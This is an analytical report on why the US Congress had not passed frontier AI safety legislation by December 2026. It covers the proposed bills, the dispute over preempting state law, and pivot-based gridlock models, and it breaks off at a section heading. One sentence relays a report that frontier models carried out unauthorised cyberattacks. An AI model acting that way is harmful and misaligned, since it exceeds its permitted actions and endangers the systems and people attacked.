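# Why legislatures delay rules for frontier AI, and how to tell what would end the delay

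## What counts as delay, and why starting from no rules matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Legislators in many countries have debated binding safety rules for the developers of these models since 2023. Some legislatures have enacted such rules, but the United States Congress has not. At the start of December 2026, no federal statute required a developer to publish a safety plan, let in an outside auditor or report an accident with a frontier model.

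Congress passed no frontier safety rules in 2023 or 2024, although its members proposed many AI bills. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 AI-related bills from those two years alone. *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) judged that every legislative effort on AI in that period had failed. The Center is an advocacy group that wanted a law, so its verdict is harsh, but it is correct about frontier safety rules.

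### What the rules would require

Most proposals combine a few duties. The fullest American version is a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. As Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would apply to companies that have trained the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year. Each would have to publish a plan for finding and managing the most severe risks and, before each new release, disclose which risks it had assessed and what it did about them. Every six months, licensed independent auditors with full access to records, staff and systems would check whether the company was following its plan. Breaches could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

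The draft ties these duties to "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model that helps to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Everyday complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software, fall outside this definition.

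Incident reporting is another common duty. California's frontier safety law, for example, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to a state office within 15 days, according to Brookings, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat.

Under all of these duties, the company still decides whether to release a model. Several 2026 bills would give the government power to stop a release. The FRONTIER Act, the safety bill that Obernolte and Trahan drew from their draft, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, or its use, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senate negotiators were considering a power to block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge such a block in federal court, Stan (2026) reported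 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Her article relayed a Reuters report based on aides and a lobbyist; the negotiators had published no text.

### How a bill becomes law in Congress

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 voting members and the Senate with 100. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the usual route for a bill. A member introduces the bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair chooses which bills get attention, and most get none. If the chair takes a bill up, the committee may hold hearings. It then amends the text at a meeting called a markup and decides by majority vote whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

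In the House, majority party leaders decide what reaches the floor. A bill under the fast procedure needs two-thirds of those voting to pass, or 290 votes if every member votes. Otherwise, the House first adopts special terms of debate for the bill and then needs only a simple majority to pass it, or 218 votes if every member votes.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes three-fifths of the chamber, normally 60 votes. Without those votes, opponents can hold a bill up indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. Mesa (2026) points out in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. Budget bills on taxes and spending can avoid this threshold under strict limits, but a duty to admit auditors is hard to present as a budget measure.

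Both chambers must then pass the same text. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but rarely does. All of this must happen within one two-year Congress. If a bill is still in committee when the Congress ends, its sponsors have to introduce it again in the next one.

In the Congress that convenes in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats (Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*) and at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If they all voted together, they would still need four Republican senators to end debate. To override a veto from President Trump, whose term runs to January 2029, they would need eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Opponents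 can stop a bill by blocking it at any one of these steps.

### Three ways to date a delay

Delay is the time between legislators recognising a problem and enacting a law on it. But people who argue about whether Congress is slow often start counting when a bill is introduced or when a majority comes to want some law. The FRONTIER Act, dated to 4 December 2026, shows how much the answers can differ.

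The delay was nearly four years, counting from when legislators recognized the issue. The Center for AI Policy places the start in early 2023, when ChatGPT had just reached the public and the leaders of both chambers convened experts and began work on frameworks.

Counted from the bill's introduction, the delay was 134 days. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, dates the introduction to 23 July. That date is slightly uncertain, because Crowell & Moring give June, when the sponsors released the broader draft. Counting from either date makes Congress look faster than it is, because if the bill dies in January and its sponsors reintroduce it, the count returns to zero even though nothing has been settled.

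If the delay starts when a majority wants some law, it may not have begun. On 16 September 2026, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The same day, ten members, three of them Republicans, urged House leaders in a letter to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). Together the two appeals had at most 117 signatories, about a hundred short of a House majority, though members who signed neither may still have wanted a law. The Center for AI Policy describes an unusual consensus in 2023 that Congress had to do something, which could date the majority to that year. But that consensus was not about a specific bill, and no vote showed how many members preferred a particular frontier safety law to none.

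Public opinion doesn't settle it either. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). That worry doesn't show that most legislators want a statute.

Time since recognition is the right measure of how long the public has gone without protection. The date a majority came to favor a law matters more for explaining the gap, because if most legislators prefer no law, Congress has made a choice and its slowness needs no explanation. Even a majority may not be enough. California's legislature passed a strict frontier bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it; he signed a milder one on 29 September 2025, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts.

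### Why the default matters

The default, or status quo, is whatever rules apply if no bill passes. It determines whom inaction hurts and how soon.

When Congress lets funding lapse, agencies have to stop much of their work and many federal employees go without pay, so members of both parties hear about it within days. Delay over public debt also does harm, but more slowly. At 5% interest, a debt of 100 grows to about 128 in five years if nobody pays any of it, so the tax rise or spending cut that each party is trying to push onto the other gets bigger while they argue. In both cases, nearly everyone will at some point prefer a poor settlement to none.

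The lack of a frontier AI statute does not put comparable pressure on everyone, because no office closes on a fixed date. A legislator who thinks federal safety rules would do more harm than good already has the federal policy he wants and can keep it without winning a vote. A legislator who fears a catastrophe has to accept a risk while he waits, and that risk may stay invisible for years and then cause harm all at once. Starting from no rules therefore favours whichever side is content with no rules, regardless of the merits.

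The effect of having no rules can also change without a vote. In 2023, the systems left without federal rules were best known for chat. By December 2026, the Associated Press notes, frontier models were solving complex multistep problems on their own and had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The unregulated activity had become more dangerous even though the law had stayed the same.

Developers face rules even without a federal AI law. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws. California's took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in their own internal use of frontier models. General statutes on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights also apply. So a company that defeats every federal bill still has to comply with several states' laws, and more states may follow. At a panel covered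 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a computer industry trade association, complained that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent duties weigh most on smaller firms.

This is why so much of the argument in Congress concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Suppose a federal law gave developers fifteen days to report an incident, while one state allowed thirty days and another only one. The two main forms are floor preemption, which would displace only the laxer thirty-day rule, and full preemption, which would displace both state rules. If Congress doesn't address preemption, courts set aside a state rule only where it conflicts with the federal one. The FRONTIER Act as introduced leaned towards full preemption and would have barred states from imposing "new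 substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covered. In November Trahan outlined a version that keeps stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

State laws affect who benefits when Congress doesn't act. A developer may strongly want a federal law if it replaces fifty sets of state rules with one. A safety advocate may oppose a federal safety law if it is weak and overrides a stronger one in California. Both positions are consistent, because each compares the federal bill with the rules that would apply without it.

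### Four diagnoses

The missing law has at least four possible explanations. They call for different remedies, so it helps to specify what we would expect to see if each were true.

Perhaps no bill can pass because, for every possible text, someone whose consent is required prefers the default. Mild bills would then fall short in votes and private counts just as strict ones do, and each change that won over one senator would lose another. A change in membership or in the 60-vote rule would help, but time alone would not. This diagnosis would be wrong if some text had 60 committed senators, a House majority and a willing President, even if leaders had not yet scheduled a vote.

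Another possibility is that each side would accept a law on the other's terms rather than never have one, but is waiting for the other to give way first. The signs would be rival texts with much in common, a dispute over one or two terms, harm to both sides from the delay, and eventually a concession by the side that the delay hurts more. The dispute over preemption looks like this. At the panel Keith covered, a Utah Republican legislator, Schruers and a privacy advocate all agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about the states' role. However, it is easy to agree in general terms, and the same dispute would arise if no compromise on preemption could get 60 votes.

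Some legislators may be waiting to learn more. They do not yet know how dangerous the models are or which rules work, and a bad law is hard to undo. Legislators with this motive would ask for studies, favour laws that expire unless Congress renews them, and change their positions when evidence comes in. The Congress of 2023 and 2024 fits this explanation, since it ended with recommendations to rely on existing law and keep monitoring developments. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was less kind when he told Saxena's audience that Congress was waiting for documented harm. If almost none of the legislators who claimed to be undecided change their positions after a serious incident, they were probably not waiting for information.

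Finally, a member may gain from refusal itself, by denying the other party a success, avoiding a challenger in the next primary, or keeping a popular complaint alive for a campaign. The New Republic's *Why I'm Nervous as Hell* argues that this applies to Senate Republicans after the 2026 elections. Three might help Democrats to end a filibuster, but the one who supplied the sixtieth vote would face a well-financed opponent from the right. The essay is opinion, and its main example is health insurance subsidies. There is also contrary evidence. Crowell & Moring note that the Senate voted 73 to 25 that November to advance a bipartisan bill on permits and data-centre energy costs. If members oppose bills because refusal benefits them, their opposition should follow the sponsor's party and the election calendar more closely than the text, and they should reject provisions that they had themselves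 proposed.

The best way to tell why senators are delaying would be to see how they respond to a better offer. A senator who is holding out for better terms should accept once the terms are good enough. One who wants more evidence should accept a law with an early expiry date, or at least move closer to accepting one. Neither offer should do much to sway a senator who benefits from refusing. But all three kinds of senator may sit in the same chamber, and a bill that needs 60 votes may need more than one kind.

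## Where the bills stopped in Congress, 2023 to December 2026

By early December 2026, neither chamber of Congress had held a floor vote on a bill that would put safety duties on frontier developers. The one decisive vote in the dispute came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Most of the later proposals never got beyond a draft, an outline or a committee.

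| Date | Proposal and sponsors | Main duties | Effect on state law | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | None | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Clause for the annual defence bill | None reported | Override of state AI laws | Congress left it out |
| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | No binding text | Override of laws that impose "undue burdens" | Recommendation to Congress |
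| March 2026 | TRUMP AMERICA AI Act: Blackburn (R) | Include audits of "high-risk" systems for political bias | Override only where state law conflicts | Draft |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Safety plan, incident reports, audits every six months | Three-year ban on state laws about model development | Discussion draft, which the sponsors split into separate bills |
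| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Safety plan, incident reports, annual audit, emergency orders | Ban on new state duties in three areas | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| September 2026 | Senate draft: Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Duty of care, federal power to block a release | Override of state AI laws | Private talks, no published text |
| 19 November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act: Trahan (D) | As in July, plus rules for AI that helps to build AI | Override of weaker state laws only | Summary, no full text |
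| 19 November 2026 | SAFE AI Act: Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Safety plan, incident reports, outside review, emergency authority | States may go further | Outline, no bill text |

### Two years of study

Congress began by studying the subject. In the autumn of 2023, then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, held nine closed forums with company heads, researchers, and labour and civil rights leaders. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap in which they backed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and asked Senate committees to write the laws. In the House, Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led a task force that published its recommendations in December 2024, a few weeks before that Congress ended.

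None of the 150 AI bills that Carvão and colleagues analysed became a frontier safety law. That count overstates the failure, because the bills covered AI of every kind and few bills become law in any Congress. The forums and the task force are stronger evidence of it, because they had the support of party leaders and still led to no floor vote on frontier safety.

The June 2026 draft would establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates models. This proposal builds on the task force's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

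Bills on narrower harms have moved faster. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) records that in January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who knowingly make or share them. The tracker still listed a bill to ban deceptive AI-made material about federal candidates as only introduced.

### Preemption with nothing in return

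In 2025 supporters of preemption tried to pass it without any federal safety rules. Republicans put the ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing it, according to Broadband Breakfast, whose *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) dates the 99–1 vote to 1 July 2025.

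Some of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium, including Ted Cruz of Texas, had backed it until it was clearly going to lose, so the margin does not show how many senators oppose preemption in every form. The Senate also did not vote on a safety duty, because the moratorium contained none. The vote is good evidence that a long, broad ban on state laws with no federal rules in exchange could not pass, but weak evidence about a shorter or narrower ban that comes with federal rules.

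Supporters of preemption tried again that year with the defence policy bill for fiscal 2026. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often try to attach measures that might fail on their own. Congress took preemption out of this bill too, as the newsletter aicentral notes in *Becoming Ungovernable*.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 (described in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The order required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the Commerce Department deemed "onerous" would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

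The order repealed no state law, and Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to do so. But a state that kept such a law could now face a federal lawsuit and lose grants. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a milder one, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, though Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, before the order existed.

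In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, tried another way to override state laws without a new statute. It voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Butler's group replied that the commission could not preempt state law either.

### What the White House and Blackburn asked for

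The December order had also called for a federal standard, and the White House published its proposal on 20 March 2026. In the four-page framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state AI laws imposing undue burdens. States would keep control of children's safety, where data centres are built and their own purchases of AI tools. aicentral judged the boundary between federal and state power too vague to base a bill on. Trade groups that include the largest developers praised the framework, while critics objected that it had no way to enforce the protections it described.

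Blackburn released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, the same month. According to the legal-briefing site Mondaq, it would override state law only where the two conflict. Courts already apply that rule by default, so the clause would have taken little power from the states. The draft would also require providers of "high-risk" systems to be audited for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. It included two existing bipartisan bills, one on children's online safety and one on unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness.

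### The trade that the June draft offered

On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft proposing binding duties on developers in exchange for a temporary freeze on some state laws. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California, joined them. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

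The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) had four titles, covering frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. Besides requiring the safety plans and audits, the frontier title would have protected whistleblowers and authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for three fiscal years. The transparency and audit rules and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

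The freeze would have covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to the draft text quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office expected the preempted laws to include a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. Her office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

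Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that lawyers at DLA Piper thought the federal draft had drawn on the same three states' laws. Developers would therefore have kept many of the duties they already had. But for three years the states would have lost the power to add to those duties, a long time given how quickly the models were changing.

Most of the recorded opposition was to the preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think its protections justified overriding the states. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, took a similar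 position.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. They expected technology companies to use the clause in court against other state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The sponsors had distinguished clearly between developing a model and using it, but a company could argue that a rule about a chatbot's behaviour forces its developer to train the model differently. If judges agreed, the freeze would apply much more broadly than its sponsors said.

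Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI also objected to the draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", Hendrix reported. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Houchin defended preemption as a way to keep fifty different sets of rules from making the United States fall behind China.

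### From one draft to many bills

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it into 11 bills that could each go to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena reported that the House Science Committee approved its share in July. Saxena's article is inconsistent about whether all 11 bills went through that committee, but probably only those on research and technology did. None had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said that leaders could recombine the bills for a vote in December.

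The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Splitting the draft let the research bills advance without waiting for agreement on state law. It also left the safety bill, at least for a time, without the popular grants and training programmes that might have attracted votes.

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also changed the definition of a "large" developer. The June draft defined it as one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The July bill instead requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both measured over 36 months. Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model, and over three years it had $60 million in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI development. The June draft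 would have exempted it from the heaviest duties, but the July bill would make it publish a safety plan and hire an auditor.

The bill would also require each large developer to have an independent audit of its compliance once a year, instead of a review every six months. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same 36 months would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would have access to their records at any time and would judge whether their plans and precautions were adequate, whereas the annual audit would check only whether they had followed those plans. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

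The emergency power the Secretary would then use was new. If the Secretary issued a provisional order stopping work on a model and the developer asked for a hearing on day 10, the Secretary would have until day 40 to rule. A final order issued that day would lapse on day 130 unless the Secretary found again that the danger persisted and renewed the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

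The same section would also restrain the government, because no federal official, including the President, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration would have to state its reasons in writing, hold a hearing if the company asked for one, and defend a final order in court if the company sued.

The bill's nine sections do not include the whistleblower protections. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also shows how far the preemption clause had changed. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. They could keep laws on other aspects of development, probably including California's rule on training data. They could also keep general laws, rules that protect minors and rules for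 their own purchases of AI.

The clause was no milder in other respects. The June freeze was to last three years, but the summary gives no expiry date for this clause, so a state that had objected to the freeze could now lose its frontier law indefinitely. Despite the word "new", the summary names the existing frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest federal regulation of AI yet proposed, but expressed doubt that either safety advocates or large companies would be entirely happy with it. According to the commentary, Obernolte is as well placed as anyone to pass the bill. He has a graduate degree in AI, and Trump has endorsed him several times.

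### Talks in the Senate

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill. Stan relayed on 14 September that it would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This is looser than the House bill's list of documents and audits, because companies could choose how to meet the goal. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

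The negotiators had not settled who would test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The House bill relies mainly on private organisations licensed by the government. If the government employed its own testers, it would depend less on auditors paid by developers, but it would need enough skilled staff to keep up with several companies at once.

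Cruz had scheduled a committee markup before the August recess, then cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety bills. In September he said the committee might still hold one. Thune's part in the talks made the draft more promising than its early stage suggested, since the majority leader largely decides which bills the Senate takes up. But the terms were reported second-hand, and a negotiator can suggest a term without intending to vote for it.

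### Two texts on 19 November

On 19 November, less than three weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The main change was a switch to floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. According to Lau and colleagues, the revision would also expand incident reporting. Developers would face new disclosure and audit rules when they use AI to create its own successors largely without people, a process called recursive self-improvement. Citing Politico, they wrote that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

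That same day, two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, joined a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, in publishing an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It combines safety plans and incident reports with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Beyer was still asking experts for advice on the bill text.

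Neither proposal had become a complete public bill by the start of December. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described Trahan's revision as a work in progress. More than two dozen House members had joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress after AI accidents. House leaders of both parties also supported adding AI provisions to that year's defence bill, but those provisions concerned exports of advanced chips to China. Obernolte had hoped for a December vote on a reunited package, but this had become unlikely because his co-author was rewriting its most contested part without his agreement.

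### Agreement on duties, dispute over the states

Each House proposal since June would make large developers publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and submit to some outside check. State legislators have proposed the same kinds of rules. A Utah bill of early 2026 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, and required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Representative Liccardo told Saxena's audience that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

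This core later expanded to include a federal power to stop a model, which was absent from the June draft but appeared in the July bill, the Senate draft and the SAFE AI outline. The exceptions to preemption also overlap, since both the White House framework and the FRONTIER Act would still let states protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

The recurring disagreement is whether states may demand more of frontier developers than Congress does. It does not follow party lines neatly. Blackburn, Maloy and Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, all wanted to leave states considerable room. Trahan, Peters and Subramanyam, all Democrats, put their names to a three-year freeze in June. A disagreement over the duties themselves may underlie this one. In February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and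 considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate. The letter is equally consistent with an objection to states making the rules and an objection to the rules themselves.

The later bills differ from the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, which would have blocked state AI laws for ten years and given nothing in return. The June draft shortened the ban to three years, limited it to laws on model development and added federal duties. The July bill narrowed the subject further but dropped the time limit, and Trahan's November version would override only weaker state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counted the June draft as the third attempt in Congress at preemption. The count is fair, but it groups the moratorium with a draft that some of the moratorium's opponents might accept because it adds federal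 duties.

Movement on state law has mostly favoured the states, while the federal duties have grown heavier. Neither chamber has voted on that combination, so nobody yet knows how many Republicans would accept it. Obernolte was willing to support federal duties that came with limits on the states, but in November he had not agreed to duties without those limits. Maloy, also a Republican, was then sponsoring a bill that had no such limits.

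## Whether any bill could beat the status quo

Perhaps Congress has no frontier AI law because every possible bill needs the consent of someone who would prefer the status quo. Political scientists check for this with spatial models, placing legislators and policies on a line and working out which policies could replace the existing one.

For frontier AI, the line measures how strict the federal rules are, from 0 for no rules to 100 for extremely heavy ones. A legislator's ideal point is the strictness she would choose if she alone decided, and between any two policies she prefers the one nearer to it. A senator with an ideal point of 25 would vote for a bill at 40 over no rules, because 40 is 15 away from her ideal and 0 is 25 away. She would reject a bill at 60, which is 35 away. When the status quo is 0, the strictest bill a legislator will accept is at twice her ideal point.

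### Bargaining against a bad default

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local votes on public spending. A school board, for example, proposes a budget, and residents can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level the law sets in advance. In Oregon that level depended on what the district had spent in 1916, so it was ample in some districts and zero in others.

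A board that wants to spend as much as possible can get a larger budget approved when the fallback is worse for the deciding voter. Suppose her ideal budget is 50. She will accept up to 60 if rejection leaves the schools with 40, and up to 100 if it leaves them with 0. Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote and a proposer with no rivals, which is a poor description of Congress. But whoever makes the proposal, people accept a bigger change when the alternative is further from what they want.

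### Pivots and veto players

Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist at Stanford, applied this reasoning to Congress. In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996), he argued that gridlock results from rules requiring more than a simple majority, and that it occurs whether or not one party controls both Congress and the presidency. In his later book *Pivotal Politics*, he argued that the decisive vote belongs to the legislator, called a pivot, who can end a filibuster or override a veto.

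If the 100 senators are lined up from the one who wants the strictest rules to the one who wants the loosest, the 60-vote pivot for a bill that tightens the rules is the sixtieth senator, and the override pivot is the sixty-seventh. If the sixtieth senator prefers the bill to the status quo, so do the 59 who want stricter rules than she does. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* sets out the order of moves in Krehbiel's model. The median legislator proposes a bill, the 60-vote pivot decides whether debate can end, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can then try to override a veto.

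Brady and Volden's *Revolving Gridlock* applies the same arithmetic to the minimum wage, which was $3.35 an hour when George H. W. Bush became president in 1989. They place the override pivot's ideal wage at $4.00. Since $4.65 is as far above that as $3.35 is below it, the pivot should have accepted any raise to $4.65 or less. Bush had proposed $4.25, and the Senate settled on $4.55 that March. Both were within that range.

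Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, developed a version that covers other countries. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before policy can change. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are veto players, while a British government with a parliamentary majority is the only one. Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as veto players multiply, as their positions move apart, and as each becomes more united internally. For example, it is hard to win the last few votes for a bill from a party whose senators all vote together.

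### A worked example

Suppose the status quo is 0 and the people who matter have these ideal points:

| Actor | Ideal point | Strictest bill acceptable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Senate median | 60 | 120 |
| 60-vote pivot | 25 | 50 |
| Override pivot | 15 | 30 |
| President | 10 | 20 |

The median senator's limit is beyond the end of the scale, so she would vote for any bill over none. To keep the example simple, we assume that the House would pass any bill the Senate would pass and override any veto the Senate would override.

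The president would sign a bill at 20 or below. He would veto a bill at 25, but 67 senators would prefer it to no rules and could override him. A bill at 35 would have the 60 votes needed to end debate but not the 67 needed to override a veto. The strictest bill that can become law is at 30, which is the most that 67 senators would accept and half of what the median senator wants. A bill needs the median senator (who would accept up to 120), the 60-vote pivot (up to 50), and either the override pivot (up to 30) or the president (up to 20), so the limit is min(120, 50, max(30, 20)) = 30.

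The gridlock interval is the range of existing policies that no bill can replace. It starts at 15 here because neither the president nor the override pivot wants rules stricter than that. Loosening a rule also takes 60 votes. If the senator who would supply the sixtieth vote for looser rules has an ideal point of 75, any existing rule between 15 and 75 would stay in place.

The veto sets the limit in this example. Moving the 60-vote pivot from 25 to 40 would leave the limit at 30, and so would abolishing the filibuster. But if the president moved from 10 to 20, the limit would rise to 40. Someone who wants a stricter law needs to know which constraint sets the limit before deciding whom to persuade.

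If the president and the override pivot are both at 0, neither will accept any rule, so nothing passes even though at least 60 senators still want one. Both have to be at 0 for this to happen. If the president were at 0 but the override pivot were at 15, Congress could still enact a bill at 30 over his veto. If the override pivot were at 0 but the president were at 10, he would sign a bill at 20.

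### Why having no rules should be easy to change

The same four ideal points give different results if some federal rules already exist:

| Status quo | President accepts up to | Override pivot accepts up to | 60-vote pivot accepts up to | Strictest bill that can pass |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| 10 | No increase | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 15 | No increase | No increase | 35 | None |

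Congress can move policy furthest when the status quo is 0, and cannot raise it at all when the status quo is 15. Magazinnik draws the same lesson from Krehbiel, that a legislature can shift an extreme status quo a long way but struggles to move a moderate one. This makes the stall over frontier AI puzzling. With no federal safety duties, the status quo is as extreme as it can be on one side, so a mild law ought to be among the easier things for Congress to pass.

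The delay should also have become more puzzling over time. Congress left the minimum wage at $3.35 for most of the 1980s. *Revolving Gridlock* argues that as prices rose, the wage fell so far behind that a majority in Congress could no longer accept it. More capable models ought to have a similar effect on legislators. A legislator who wanted no rules for the chatbots of 2023 might want rules at 15 for systems that can carry out cyberattacks.

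The simplest answer is that the president and the override pivot are both at 0. President Trump's public statements give this some support. The Associated Press reported that he has resisted anything that might hold back the industry, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that he called the fears about AI a "hoax" in September. But his White House asked Congress for a national standard in March, and the voluntary accord he signed with AI companies in September left room for later regulation. A president with an ideal point of 5 who wanted something in return for his signature could have said and done all of this. So the record does not establish that he is at exactly 0, and no vote shows where the sixty-seventh senator is.

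If all the pivots would accept some mild bill, something other than their preferences must be stopping it. The possible obstacles in the record are the dispute over state law, leaders' control of the floor, and rivalry between committees.

### Preemption as a second dimension

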